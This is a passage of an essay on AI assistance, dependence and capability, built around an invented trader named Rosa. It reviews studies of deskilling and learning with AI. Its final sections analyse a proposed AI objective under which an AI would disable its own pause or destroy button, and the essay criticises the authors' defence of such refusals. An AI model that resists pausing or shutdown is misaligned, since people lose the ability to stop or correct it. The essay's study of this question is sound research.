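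A refusal for Rosa's own good needs a different defence. London and Heidari accept paternalism towards a competent adult only under four conditions:

- The helper knows what she would choose on reflection.
- She is ignorant of a fact that would lead her to choose it.
- Nobody can tell her the fact in the circumstances.
- The burden on her doesn't outweigh the risk of her missing out.

One example is someone who drags a distracted friend off the wrong train. A chatbot that won't draft Rosa's letter can rarely meet the third condition, because it could tell her why it thinks she should negotiate.

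London and Heidari call domination the antithesis of assistance. A dominating agent has enough power over a person's information or circumstances to make her serve its goals, whatever hers are. If Rosa learned about her rights as a tenant only from the AI, a company with a stake in rented housing could have it leave some of them out. London and Heidari's condition compares Rosa's options before and after something happens, so a power that nobody has used doesn't affect the result. On Pettit's definition, by contrast, the company already dominates Rosa the day before it asks for her messages if it could cut her off at will.

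### Discretion and ordinary dependence

Supporters of the third view can object that hardly anyone produces their own opportunities. If every form of dependence cancelled a capability, nobody would have any capabilities. Sen remarks that complete independence from other people's help and goodwill may be hard to achieve, and is sometimes not the most important goal.

Pettit doesn't go that far. As Qizilbash explains, he accepts that people depend on one another in many ways and objects only to "inimical" dependence. In his 2001 article, Pettit calls a power to interfere arbitrary if the person who holds it doesn't have to be guided by the interests of those it affects, which suggests how to recognise such dependence. Rosa's postman isn't allowed to withhold her letters because he thinks she doesn't deserve them. A wholesaler can refuse to sell her onions, but he loses the sale and she can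 buy them elsewhere. There may be only one water company, but in many places the law requires it to supply her and limits its grounds for cutting her off.

So the number of people Rosa depends on matters little. She is at a supplier's discretion if it can cut her off without having to justify itself, loses little by doing so, and leaves her with no alternative. All of these are matters of degree, and Pettit concedes that it takes judgment or stipulation to say how much dependence is too much. An assessor therefore can't use his view to decide exactly how many kinds of letter to count, but she can report that Rosa is able to deal with nine kinds and add who could take away her ability to deal with seven of them.

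Rosa would not necessarily be freer without the AI. If her neighbour reads the tax forms as a favour, part of her *unaided* capability also depends on someone's goodwill. Pettit wrote that a disabled person who desperately needs particular helpers will be "disposed to placate them at any cost". Suppose another trader lets her brother-in-law decide how to run her stall because he reads all her post. An AI could make her more independent, even though a company could withdraw it. The company has power over far more people than the brother-in-law does, but less reason to take an interest in her stall.

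Accidental interruptions matter as well as other people's discretion. A broken cable doesn't put Rosa in anyone's power, but it still makes her miss her deadline. An assessor who looked only for domination would overlook this, which is a further reason to keep Sen's question of whether she can actually do the task.

### What each remedy changes

If Rosa had a legal entitlement to the service, the company could still cut her off, but not at will. It might have to give reasons and several months' notice, let her take her records with her, and provide someone she could appeal to. She would also need a way to complain that didn't require the AI, since she might otherwise have to write to the company in a language she reads badly.

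An entitlement against the company wouldn't have helped her in June 2026, because Anthropic was obeying the government. Protecting her would have required limits on the government. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the export regulations were a strained fit for the order, but the government lifted the controls after weeks of negotiation with Anthropic. The company, too, had reason to stay on good terms with someone more powerful. Entitlements are also of little use against a firm that has run out of money. Second Sight's users might have benefited more from a rule requiring the company to deposit its software and repair instructions with a third party, who would release them if the company stopped providing support.

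The company can still cut Rosa off if it has rivals, but she can cope more easily if she can switch to one of them. This works only if another AI handles her language well enough and she can transfer what the first one has stored about her licence and takings. It protects her less if the rivals answer to the same government. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Accounts with both companies would have protected a trader better against a decision by one of them than against a decision by the US government.

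A model that runs on Rosa's own device keeps working when a company closes her account. This is already practical for some people. Willison (2026), who writes a software blog, described in November what a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters could do on his laptop. Rosa has only a phone, so she might have to use a smaller model that makes more mistakes. She would also need someone to install it and update it when the tax rules changed, and if only her nephew could do that, she would depend on him instead of the company. Second Sight's users likewise still depended on the company, even though the implants were in their own bodies.

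Learning to read the letters gives Rosa an ability that no supplier can withdraw, but it takes time, and she may never learn to deal with all ten kinds. It also weakens the company's hold over the tasks she still uses the AI for. If she lost the AI after a year of using the teaching version, she would no longer be able to deal with three kinds of letter, compared with eight if it had spent the year doing the work for her. If the company then demanded her customers' messages, she would lose much less by refusing.

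## What people can do after the AI is taken away

How much Rosa loses by refusing the company's demands depends on how well she can read on her own after a year with the AI. In the invented table, she can handle six kinds of letter by herself after using the teaching version, but only one after using the version that does the work for her. Researchers have looked for similar effects in real people by letting them use an AI, taking it away and testing them again.

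A poor result on such a test can mean two things. If someone does worse than she did before she had the AI, she has lost an ability. If she only does worse than similar people who practised without AI, she may have improved, but by less than she could have. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses its title term for a novice who never gets good, and contrasts this with deskilling, in which an expert gets worse because she stops practising. Rosa's fall from two kinds of letter to one would be deskilling. Most of the experiments compare AI users with other people, so they are better evidence about never-skilling than about deskilling.

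### Gains that lasted without the AI

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents working for a large American software firm. The firm gradually introduced a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3 that followed each chat and suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. With the tool, they resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. Occasionally it broke down unexpectedly for minutes or hours, and the agents had to work without it. During large outages they still finished chats 15 to 25 per cent faster than before they had the tool.

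These estimates are noisy because outages were rare, and customers may have brought different problems on those days. They also measure how long a chat took, not whether it solved the problem. But the timing suggests the agents had learned something. During outages one month after getting the tool, they were hardly faster than they had been before they got it, but after three months they were clearly faster. The gain appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think these agents learned by trying out the AI's wording and seeing how customers reacted, although agents who follow advice may also be keener to learn.

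Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, found that practising with AI improved people's writing even after the AI was taken away. In their first experiment, 2,238 people recruited online took a short lesson on five principles of professional writing. Some then practised rewriting a cover letter with an AI tool that applied the principles, some practised alone, and some didn't practise. Everybody then rewrote a new letter without AI. Those who had practised with the tool did better than those who had practised alone by 0.38 standard deviations, which puts the average person in the AI group ahead of roughly 65 per cent of those who practised alone. The lead was just as large a day later, although the AI group had typed only about a quarter as much while practising.

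GPT-4o marked the letters, and it could have favoured people who had learned to write like an AI, but marks from a different model, Claude, gave similar results. Human judges who compared letters in pairs also preferred the AI group's, but by a smaller margin. They chose the AI group's letters 54 per cent of the time and letters by people who had practised alone 50 per cent of the time.

In a further experiment with 2,997 participants, practising with the AI improved later unaided letters slightly more than personal feedback from professional editors did, though human judges were equally likely to offer the two groups an interview. In another, with 2,003 participants, some people only looked at a letter the AI had rewritten, without practising, and improved as much as those who had used the tool. People seem to have learned from the AI by seeing the five principles applied in an actual letter.

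Undergraduates also learned more with an AI in an experiment by Contractor and Reyes (2026), *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. The 210 students had 35 minutes to study blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. Some could use ChatGPT (GPT-4o), and the others could use only traditional sources. On an unaided test immediately afterwards, the students allowed to use AI scored 6.3 percentage points higher, or 0.25 standard deviations. A week later, their lead was 0.27 standard deviations.

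About 69 per cent of these students used AI, and far more of them asked it to explain difficult ideas than to draft their answers. They spent less time drafting and more time reading and looking for information. However, students who had used AI while learning also broke the rules more often during the test, which may have raised their marks and makes the scores harder to trust.

In other studies, the gain disappeared when the AI was taken away. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, cite an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which AI improved people's emails and performance reviews, but not what they later wrote without it. They also cite Wiles and colleagues, who compared AI to an "exoskeleton" because consultants without technical training could do data-science tasks better with it but lost the advantage without it. Rosa is in this position at the start of the year,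 when she can deal with seven kinds of letter only while her phone is working.

### When the AI does the practice

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which high school students practised a new mathematical concept without AI, with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a tutoring version that gave teacher-designed hints and avoided giving solutions. According to the summary in *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), students with the plain chatbot did better on the practice problems than students without AI, but worse on a later test that everyone took without AI. Students with the tutoring version did no worse on that test than those who had practised without AI.

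*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which a much shorter exposure had a similar effect. The researchers recruited 354 Americans online to solve 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. The researchers then removed the AI without warning. On the last three problems, that group solved 57 per cent and skipped 20 per cent, while the comparison group solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

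This experiment exaggerated the gap, because Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved too few of the early problems. That removed weak participants from the comparison group, but not weak participants who had got their answers from the AI. A second experiment, with 667 people, selected them by a test before anyone had AI. The gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent solved, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Afterwards, participants reported how they had used the AI:

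| Use of the AI | Share of the AI group | Test problems solved | Test problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for direct answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Comparison group without AI | – | 77% | 7% |

The people who didn't use the AI did better than the comparison group, though the AI can't have taught them fractions. They were probably better at fractions or more determined from the start, even though the groups had scored similarly on the easy first test. Such differences may also explain some of the gap between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints, so the gap doesn't by itself show that asking for answers rather than hints does the damage.

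A skipped problem is also weak evidence about capability. Participants knew that their pay didn't depend on correct answers, so some may have skipped problems they could solve, like Sen's fasting person, who could eat but doesn't. But skipping doesn't explain the whole gap. In the first experiment, people who had lost the AI correctly solved about 71 per cent of the problems they attempted, while the others solved about 83 per cent. In the second experiment, the figures were about 79 and 83 per cent.

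Shen and Tamkin tested people who were learning something new for their work. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas behind Trio, reading code and finding errors. On average, the AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, and didn't finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on finding errors, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them.

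Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings to see how each person had used the assistant. Four people had it write the code, and they averaged 39 per cent on the quiz. Seven asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, and they averaged 65 per cent. Two had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result, and they averaged 86 per cent. The groups are too small to support a firm conclusion, and people chose their own way of working. Still, someone who saw only the finished code could hardly have told the last two people from the first four, just as they could hardly have told the two Rosas apart.

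The quiz tested the skills a programmer needs to check an AI's code, so people who let the AI do everything may also get worse at supervising it. Supervision was the part of the work that still seemed to be Rosa's own even when she couldn't write the letter.

### Doctors who already had the skill

The clearest claim of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer, and a common measure of their skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Late in 2021 the centres introduced ENDO-AID, an Olympus system that marks suspected growths on the screen,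 and used it only on some days.

In the three months before AI was introduced to assist with colonoscopies, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did without the AI. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the system and were less focused without it.

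But the AI wasn't the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The doctors may have been more rushed, and the researchers had no record of how long they took to inspect the bowel. The patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex didn't capture. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first period. A change in the patients or the workload could explain that, but so could the doctors becoming less attentive in general.

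A longer study found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one hospital for three years after it put an AI system in half of its examination rooms. The study covered 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), and compared 2,356 examinations with the system to 2,356 without it, matched for similar patients. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI arrived kept improving even without it, and the others stayed about the same.

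This doesn't refute the Polish result. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the study reassuring but notes that it came from a single centre and that developers of the AI system were on the research team. It also attributes the Polish decline especially to less experienced doctors, although all 19 doctors in the Polish study were highly experienced. The two studies also differ on who is at risk. The Polish centres with the best detection rates declined the most, which may have been a return to normal after an unusually good period, while in the other study the best doctors gained the most. Okumura's team wrote in *Reply to Henry and East* that studies of deskilling in colonoscopy differ too much in length, participants and method to allow definite conclusions, which seems right. The Polish figures are a good reason to keep testing doctors without AI, but they don't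 establish that AI made these doctors worse.

### Who decides when the AI helps

A chess experiment gives some reason to doubt that people will learn to use an AI well, even if the effect depends on how they use it. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes how researchers enrolled more than 200 chess students in a twelve-week training programme. All the students got tips from an AI at moments the system chose, and half could also press a button for help whenever they wanted.

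By the end, the students with the help button had improved by 30 per cent and the others by 64 per cent. Students with the button asked for help about five times a game in the first week and eleven times a game in the last. They also played 24 per cent fewer training games, and many said that using the button made training feel less rewarding. Asking for help with trivial moves or with moves far beyond their level did little harm. The loss came from asking for help with problems that were difficult but within reach, where they would have learned most by struggling. More motivated students lost less, but stronger players lost no less than beginners.

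The experiment shows that an extra choice can leave learners with less ability than they would have had without it. It doesn't show that chess players would do better without AI, because every student had some AI help and both groups improved. The result supports Ferdman's view that willpower is a poor defence when the easy way is always available. It also makes Rosa's AI harder to design, because a button that always gives her the finished letter adds to what she can do today but may reduce what she can do next year.

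Cash and colleagues conclude that people who leave the thinking behind a skill entirely to an AI should expect to learn the skill more slowly or lose it, but that people who stay involved can avoid much of this harm and may even gain. They are less worried about basic abilities such as attention and working memory, because practice hardly improves these and so a lack of it may do little damage. They admit that it is far too early to know what happens after years of use, or to people who start as young children.

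This is a sensible reading of a small literature, but "staying involved" needs a more exact meaning. In the cover-letter experiments, people who only looked at an AI's letter, without rewriting anything, learned as much as anybody. The letter gave them a finished example of the principles they had just studied. Lira and colleagues point out that a finished answer to a fractions problem shows much less about how to reach it. So learning may depend mainly on whether the AI's output shows the learner how to do the next task, and whether she looks at it closely enough to notice.

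Results for similar tasks conflict. Cash and colleagues report an experiment by Melumad and Yun in which people learned about a topic from either an AI or a Google search, then advised a friend without help. The AI users learned less and gave shorter, less helpful advice. Contractor and Reyes found the opposite among students who studied a topic, had to write an essay and expected a test. The essay and test may have led the students to go beyond skimming the AI's explanations.

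### Whether people know which ability is theirs

A person who wants to know how much she could still do without the AI usually has to guess. A bad guess matters if she turns down a reading class because she thinks she has learned enough, or lets her AI subscription lapse just before a deadline.

In the cover-letter experiments, practising with AI didn't appear to make people overrate themselves. They rated their own writing about as highly as people who had practised alone, and were about as likely to ask for more feedback. If anything, they underrated their progress, because they had learned more than the others but didn't report learning more. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers who had AI reported learning less than those who didn't, and they had in fact learned less.

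People are worse at judging what the AI adds. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2025 study by Becker and colleagues in which experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them 24 per cent faster. Afterwards they believed they had been about 20 per cent faster, but they had been 19 per cent slower. They misjudged their speed with the AI, not their skill without it. But someone who overestimates what the tool adds may underestimate her own skill, and she needs to judge both to know which part of a result is hers.

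Knowing about the problem may not be enough to solve it. The chess students realised they were relying on the AI too much but still relied on it more each week. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), a set of interviews with junior software developers, found that most thought they learned less deeply with AI. One said it sometimes feels as if "without AI, you wouldn't be doing so well". A developer can have this suspicion for years without finding out whether it is true if her job never requires her to work without the tool.

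### What a test without the AI leaves out

Few of the experiments lasted long enough to show much about habits. Liu and colleagues' participants used the AI for about ten minutes, and Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz straight after the task. Lira and colleagues waited a day, and Contractor and Reyes a week. The chess programme ran for twelve weeks. The studies of support agents and doctors covered months or years of real work, but the researchers had less control over other changes during that time. Small losses might add up over years, or people might notice them and start practising again.

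The tests also tend to take away more than the AI. Rosa's unaided capability includes what she can do with her dictionary and her neighbour's help. Contractor and Reyes's students took the test without the internet or any other resource, and Liu and colleagues asked people not to use outside sources, so these tests come closer to measuring internal capability. An outage at a call centre comes closer to testing unaided capability, because the agents lose the AI's suggestions but otherwise work as usual.

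Sudden removal is also a special case, because someone who loses a tool in the middle of a task hasn't had time to find another way of doing it. If Rosa's AI shut down permanently, she might do badly with the first letter and much better with the fifth, after she had found her old forms and arranged to see her neighbour on Sundays. None of these experiments measured how quickly people recover, and Cash and colleagues list refresher training among the open questions.

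It can be hard to make sure that people tested without AI are not using it. In Shen and Tamkin's early trials on one online platform, 35 per cent of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25 per cent still did after stricter instructions. The researchers changed platforms and used screen recordings to check for AI use. An online test that only asks people not to use AI may therefore overstate what they can do alone.

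The biggest omission from a test without AI is skill at directing and checking the AI. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, a survey of programmers published in November 2026, found that they read less documentation when they work with AI and learn fewer programming languages, or learn them more superficially. It also suggests that they are getting better at designing software and directing AI agents, which carry out longer tasks by themselves. A test without AI would record only the loss. To measure both, researchers could add a second test in which everyone has an AI that makes some mistakes, and count how many each person catches. For Rosa, one of the mistakes might be a tax form that gives her takings as her income.

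The tools have also changed, from the GPT-3-based system the support agents used to GPT-5, the newest model in any of these experiments. Shen and Tamkin point out that people using a chatbot have to think about what to ask, and some of their participants spent several minutes composing a single question. They expect people to learn even less from AI agents that don't need such questions. But a newer AI could also explain better and adapt its lessons more closely to the learner, so people could learn more or less depending on what the developer builds.

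### The two versions of Rosa's year

Rosa uses the teaching version of her AI in much the same way as the people in the studies who kept or gained ability. She tries an answer before the AI corrects it, like a student with the tutoring chatbot, and she hears an explanation of each letter, like the programmers who asked about concepts. There is good reason to expect her to read better after a year of this than after a year of pressing "send". We can't tell from the evidence whether she would learn to deal with six kinds of letter, because nobody in these studies was learning to answer officials in a language they read badly.

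The version that does the work for Rosa could still teach her something, since the support agents and the letter writers both learned from text that an AI had written. But the support agents saw within moments how a customer reacted, while Rosa may wait weeks for the tax office to reply, if it replies at all. The letter writers could read the AI's example easily and had just been taught what to look for. Rosa can barely read the drafts, so she would probably learn little from them unless the AI read them aloud and explained them.

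There is less evidence that Rosa would lose the ability to answer one of her original two kinds of letter, as she does in this version of the invented example. The Polish doctors may have lost some skill they already had, but the cause is uncertain, and the fractions experiments tested people minutes after they lost the AI. Rosa would be most at risk if she also gave the AI the two kinds of letter she used to answer herself, because she would stop practising them.

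How much Rosa loses by relying on the AI also depends on what she would have done if she had never had it. In most of the experiments, the alternative to using AI was practising, so people who let the AI do the work missed a chance to learn. Before Rosa had the AI, she took difficult letters to a neighbour, who read them for her. If she would have kept doing that, she would have learned little without the AI either, and the version that does the work for her has mainly saved the neighbour some time. If the AI had led her to give up an evening class, however, she would have lost a chance to learn.

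These findings don't show whether the letters Rosa can answer only with the AI should count. Someone who counts only developed abilities will think that only the teaching version has made her better off. Someone who counts any real opportunity will credit her with nine kinds of letter under both versions, but may still prefer the teaching version because she would cope better with an outage. A supporter of the extended mind thesis can accept every score and still say that the test assessed Rosa without part of her mind.

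## What an AI does if it counts its own help as the person's power

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025; revised August 2026) proposes a measure of success for an AI built to enlarge what people can do. The measure counts all of the AI's own help toward what people can do. Jobst Heitzig works at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham is an independent researcher.

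Heitzig and Potham want the AI to keep a wide range of possible goals within everyone's reach rather than work out what each person wants, because people's preferences change and are hard to infer from behaviour. They compare the choice between this objective and ordinary reward-based AI to the dispute between traditional welfare theory and the capability approach.

### How the measure works

A *human power metric* measures how many different goals a person can attain, and an AI could try to raise it. Heitzig and Potham start with a list of possible goals. For each one, the AI estimates the person's *goal-attainment capability*, C, which is the discounted probability that she would attain the goal if she pursued it. "Discounted" means later success counts for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a goal she is certain to attain in ten steps has a C of about 0.90.

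The AI then combines these numbers into the person's *individual power*:

I = log₂ (C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + C₃^ζ + …)

The exponent ζ (zeta) has to be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham favour 2. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes then has log₂ (1² + 1²) = 1 bit of power. Someone with four possible goals, each attainable with probability one half, has log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities therefore favours a few reliable options over many doubtful ones. Each further bit doubles the number of goals the person could attain with certainty.

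When the AI calculates C, it works out how the person would act under each possible goal while holding its own behaviour in each situation fixed, as Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) explain in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. The metric therefore measures aided capability. If the AI is going to translate Rosa's letters, for example, her chance of answering them already includes the translation.

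An AI with this objective also takes account of people's mistakes. Suppose Rosa wants either to dispute a tax bill or to pay it in instalments, and gives the wrong instruction one time in ten. If the AI acts on her first instruction, C is 0.99 × 0.9, or 0.89, for each goal. If it asks her to confirm and starts again whenever her answers don't match, C rises to 0.96, although the extra question takes time. A second confirmation would lower C slightly. The AI would therefore ask once, which makes Rosa's choice more likely to determine what the letter says.

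The older measure, called *empowerment*, doesn't depend on the agent's goals. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors later register, which is roughly how many distinguishable results the agent could produce. Researchers have used it to train assistants that aren't told what their users want. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) reports that coding assistants trained this way did better than the alternatives in tests with simulated programmers. But Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that the measure can reward giving a person useless influence. In their example, an assistant can either give a person control of seven switches that don't affect any of her four possible goals, or let her attain whichever goal she has. Over three steps, the switches are worth 9 bits and the goals only 3.7, so an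 assistant that maximizes the measure would choose the switches and leave her unable to attain any of the goals.

### Rosa's year in bits

We can apply Heitzig and Potham's formula to Rosa by treating each of her ten kinds of letter as a goal, looking at a single step and ignoring discounting. With the AI's help, she is certain to be able to deal with nine kinds, so her power is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. Her power is the same at the start, after a year of teaching and after a year of having the AI do the work for her. Her present power therefore gives the AI no reason to prefer teaching.

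Including Rosa's future power doesn't necessarily change this. Heitzig and Potham want the AI to take into account power in later periods too, but if it expects to be available in all of them, Rosa can deal with nine kinds of letter every month in either version. Teaching could score slightly worse, because explaining a letter takes longer than answering it.

Teaching does raise the score if it makes the help more reliable. Suppose the AI gets one letter in ten seriously wrong, so C is 0.9 for each of the nine kinds and Rosa's power is 2.87 bits. If she learned to read well enough to catch half of these mistakes, C would rise to 0.95 and her power to 3.02 bits. Heitzig and Potham expect that an AI with their objective would teach people useful skills, though they call this an intuition. The example supports that expectation when a person's skill improves on the AI's work, but not when it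 only duplicates that work.

To add up power across people and over time, Heitzig and Potham convert it into a penalty that the AI tries to keep low. With the simplest settings, each person's penalty is 1 divided by the number of goals she could attain with certainty. Someone with two such goals, or one bit of power, has a penalty of ½, and someone with one goal, or zero bits, has a penalty of 1. Taking away a person's last choice between two goals therefore adds ½. Giving more options to one other person who already has two can never make up for this, because her penalty starts at ½ and always stays above zero.

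There is good reason to include everyone in the calculation. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants in simulated grid worlds to raise one user's empowerment, calculated with a version of the older measure. Depending on the set-up, this lowered a bystander's empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of the worlds. For example, an assistant might move a box out of the user's way and into the bystander's.

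But the protection for a person's last choice applies to her aided power. At the start, Rosa could deal with two kinds of letter without the AI, which is one bit. After a year of having the work done for her, she can deal with only one kind without it, which is zero bits. She has lost the choice that Heitzig and Potham wanted to protect, but her penalty stays at 1/9 throughout because she still has the AI's help.

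### Help that lasts and help that has to continue

Heitzig and Potham tested their objective in a small simulated grid world. A locked door that the simulated person couldn't open stood between her and a green square she wanted to reach. The robot didn't know her goal. Its objective counted every open cell as a possible goal, and it learned by trial and error which actions increased her power.

In each of five training runs from different random starting points, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move aside so that the person could get through. It learned these steps, without a separate reward for any of them, because the person could reach more cells once the door was open and the way was clear.

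This is *lasting help*, because the person could still get through if somebody then switched the robot off. The robot also has to move aside for the help to last, since it would block her way if it shut down in the doorway. If the door had a spring and the robot had to hold it open, that would be *continuing help*, which benefits the person only while the robot keeps providing it. If she could reach four cells with the door closed and sixteen with it open, either robot would raise her power from two bits to four, ignoring discounting. Her power would fall back to two bits if the robot holding the door left, but not if the other robot did.

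The experiment shows that a robot can learn several useful steps from this objective without knowing what the person wants. It involved only one person and one map, and it doesn't show whether the robot would choose lasting help over continuing help, because the setup didn't offer that choice.

The AI that answers Rosa's letters for her provides only continuing help. The version that teaches her also provides continuing help with three kinds of letter, but its help with four other kinds is lasting, because she can now deal with them herself. The AI could also give lasting help without teaching her a new skill. It could help her persuade the licensing office to write to her in her own language, or prepare a folder of printed replies that she only has to date and sign. Either would let her deal with more letters unaided.

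### When the AI would disable its own off switch

The difference matters when somebody wants to turn the AI off. Proposition 10 of the 2026 version is about one person and an AI with two buttons. One pauses the AI until the person restarts it, and the other destroys it. The AI can disable either button. The person has y bits of power while the AI is running and only x bits when it isn't, so its help adds d = y − x bits.

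A working pause button also lets the person decide whether the AI runs, which Heitzig and Potham count as one extra bit. The drawback, by their measure, is that she may use the button and lose the AI's help for a while. They conclude that the AI will usually disable the destroy button, because using it would end the AI's help permanently. It will leave the pause button working unless it expects the person to use the buttons too often or its help is worth too much.

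They illustrate this with a simulation in which y is 100, x is 90 and the AI discounts power by a factor of 0.99 per step. Unless the chance of destruction is negligible, the AI leaves only the pause button working when the chance of a pause at each step is below about 1 in 11, and disables both buttons when it is higher.

The proof in the appendix appears to contain an error. It measures power in bits, and by the paper's equation 7, y bits should enter the calculation as −2^(αy), where α is a negative number set by how strongly the AI avoids inequality between people and over time. The proof uses −y^α instead. That expression was correct in the 2025 paper, which measured power in this example by the number of goals, so it was probably left in by mistake when the measure changed to bits.

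Redoing the calculation with equation 7 gives a different condition, which does not appear in either paper. Let p be the chance at each step that the person has the AI paused, and γ the AI's discount factor. With α = −1, which corresponds to the simple penalty above, the AI leaves the pause button working only if

γp < 1 / (2^d − 1).

Heitzig and Potham's approximation for large x and y is γp < 1/d. In both versions, the AI tolerates less pausing as its help becomes more valuable, but the limit falls much faster in the corrected version, by about half for each extra bit once d is large. In the published example, where d is 10, the correction lowers the limit from about 1 in 11 to about 1 in 1,000.

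For Rosa, the corrected condition follows from simple fractions. At the start, her penalty is 1/9 if the AI is running and she can't pause it. A working pause button doubles her options, so her penalty is 1/18 while the AI runs. While it is paused, she can deal with two kinds of letter and also choose whether to restart it, so her penalty is 1/4. The AI leaves the button working if

(1 − γp)/18 + γp/4 < 1/9,

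which means that γp must be below 2/7. The same calculation gives the other limits:

| | Letters without the AI | Letters with the AI | Value of the AI's help, in bits | The AI allows pausing if γp is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 9 | 2.17 | 2/7 |
| After a year, teaching version | 6 | 9 | 0.58 | no limit |
| After a year, doing-it-for-her version | 1 | 9 | 3.17 | 1/8 |

If each step is a day and γ is close to 1, the AI at first lets Rosa pause it only if it expects her to do so on fewer than about two days in seven. After a year of doing the work for her, it lets her pause it only if it expects her to do so on fewer than about one day in eight. After a year of teaching her, it lets her pause it as often as she likes. In general, the limit is the number of kinds of letter she can handle alone divided by the number she can handle only with the AI. The limit disappears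 once she can handle at least half of the nine kinds alone, because the AI's help then adds no more than the one bit that the button gives her.

The same corrected calculation gives a different result for destruction. Suppose γ is 0.99 and Rosa never pauses the AI. At the start, the AI leaves the destroy button working only if the chance that she presses it on a given day is below about 1 in 1,600. That threshold falls to about 1 in 3,400 after a year in which the AI does the work for her, and rises to about 1 in 400 after a year in which it teaches her. Even after a year of teaching, the AI would resist permanent removal unless it thought she was very unlikely to press the button.

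These calculations assume that the AI always takes the action with the highest score. Heitzig and Potham recommend "soft" maximization, in which the AI favours higher-scoring actions but doesn't always take the highest, partly because their measure may leave out something important about power. Such an AI might sometimes leave a button working when disabling it scored higher, but it would still favour disabling it.

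### Whether the AI would make Rosa dependent

An AI with this objective gains nothing from Rosa's dependence as such. If she can pause it, her unaided capability affects the score. Suppose γp is 1/10, so the AI leaves the pause button working in every version. Rosa's average penalty is 0.10 after a year of having the work done for her, but would be about 0.06 after a year of teaching. The AI would then have a reason to teach her, if it could do so without too much delay.

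But this reason depends on the AI expecting to be absent. If it expects Rosa never to pause it, her penalty is 1/18 in both versions. If it has disabled both buttons, her penalty is 1/9 however little she can do alone, because the calculation no longer includes any time without the AI. Dependence can therefore perpetuate itself, because the AI has more reason to disable the pause button if Rosa has come to rely on it, and less reason to help her become independent once the button is disabled. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume that it may break down, which would keep her unaided capability in the calculation.

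An AI that looked further ahead might avoid this. It scores better by teaching Rosa and leaving the pause button working than by disabling the button, so it would choose teaching if it could teach her quickly enough. The problem is more serious where teaching is slow or impossible, as it may be for someone with little free time or a disability that prevents her from learning the task. Such people also gain a lot from the AI's help and may most need to be able to stop it when it goes wrong.

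### Does it matter, if people have more power?

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their AI might sometimes refuse to let people pause or destroy it. They reply that it would refuse only when refusing increased total human power, so it isn't clear that refusing would be undesirable.

The reply is convincing for some short delays. If an AI is steering a wheelchair across a busy road, pausing it halfway could leave the user stranded in traffic, so it would be reasonable for the AI to finish crossing first. Rosa might also be glad that her AI finished submitting a form two minutes before the deadline. But in these cases the AI only postpones a pause, whereas in Proposition 10 it can disable the button indefinitely.

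The reply about the disabled button assumes that Rosa's power includes what the AI does for her, since otherwise refusing to be paused would not increase "human power". Someone who counts only developed abilities would say that disabling the button gives her no new ability and takes away a choice. On Pettit's view, the AI would now have the kind of power over Rosa that makes her nine kinds of letter insecure. The reply works best on the view that any real opportunity counts, but even someone who holds that view can object that being able to stop the AI is a real opportunity too.

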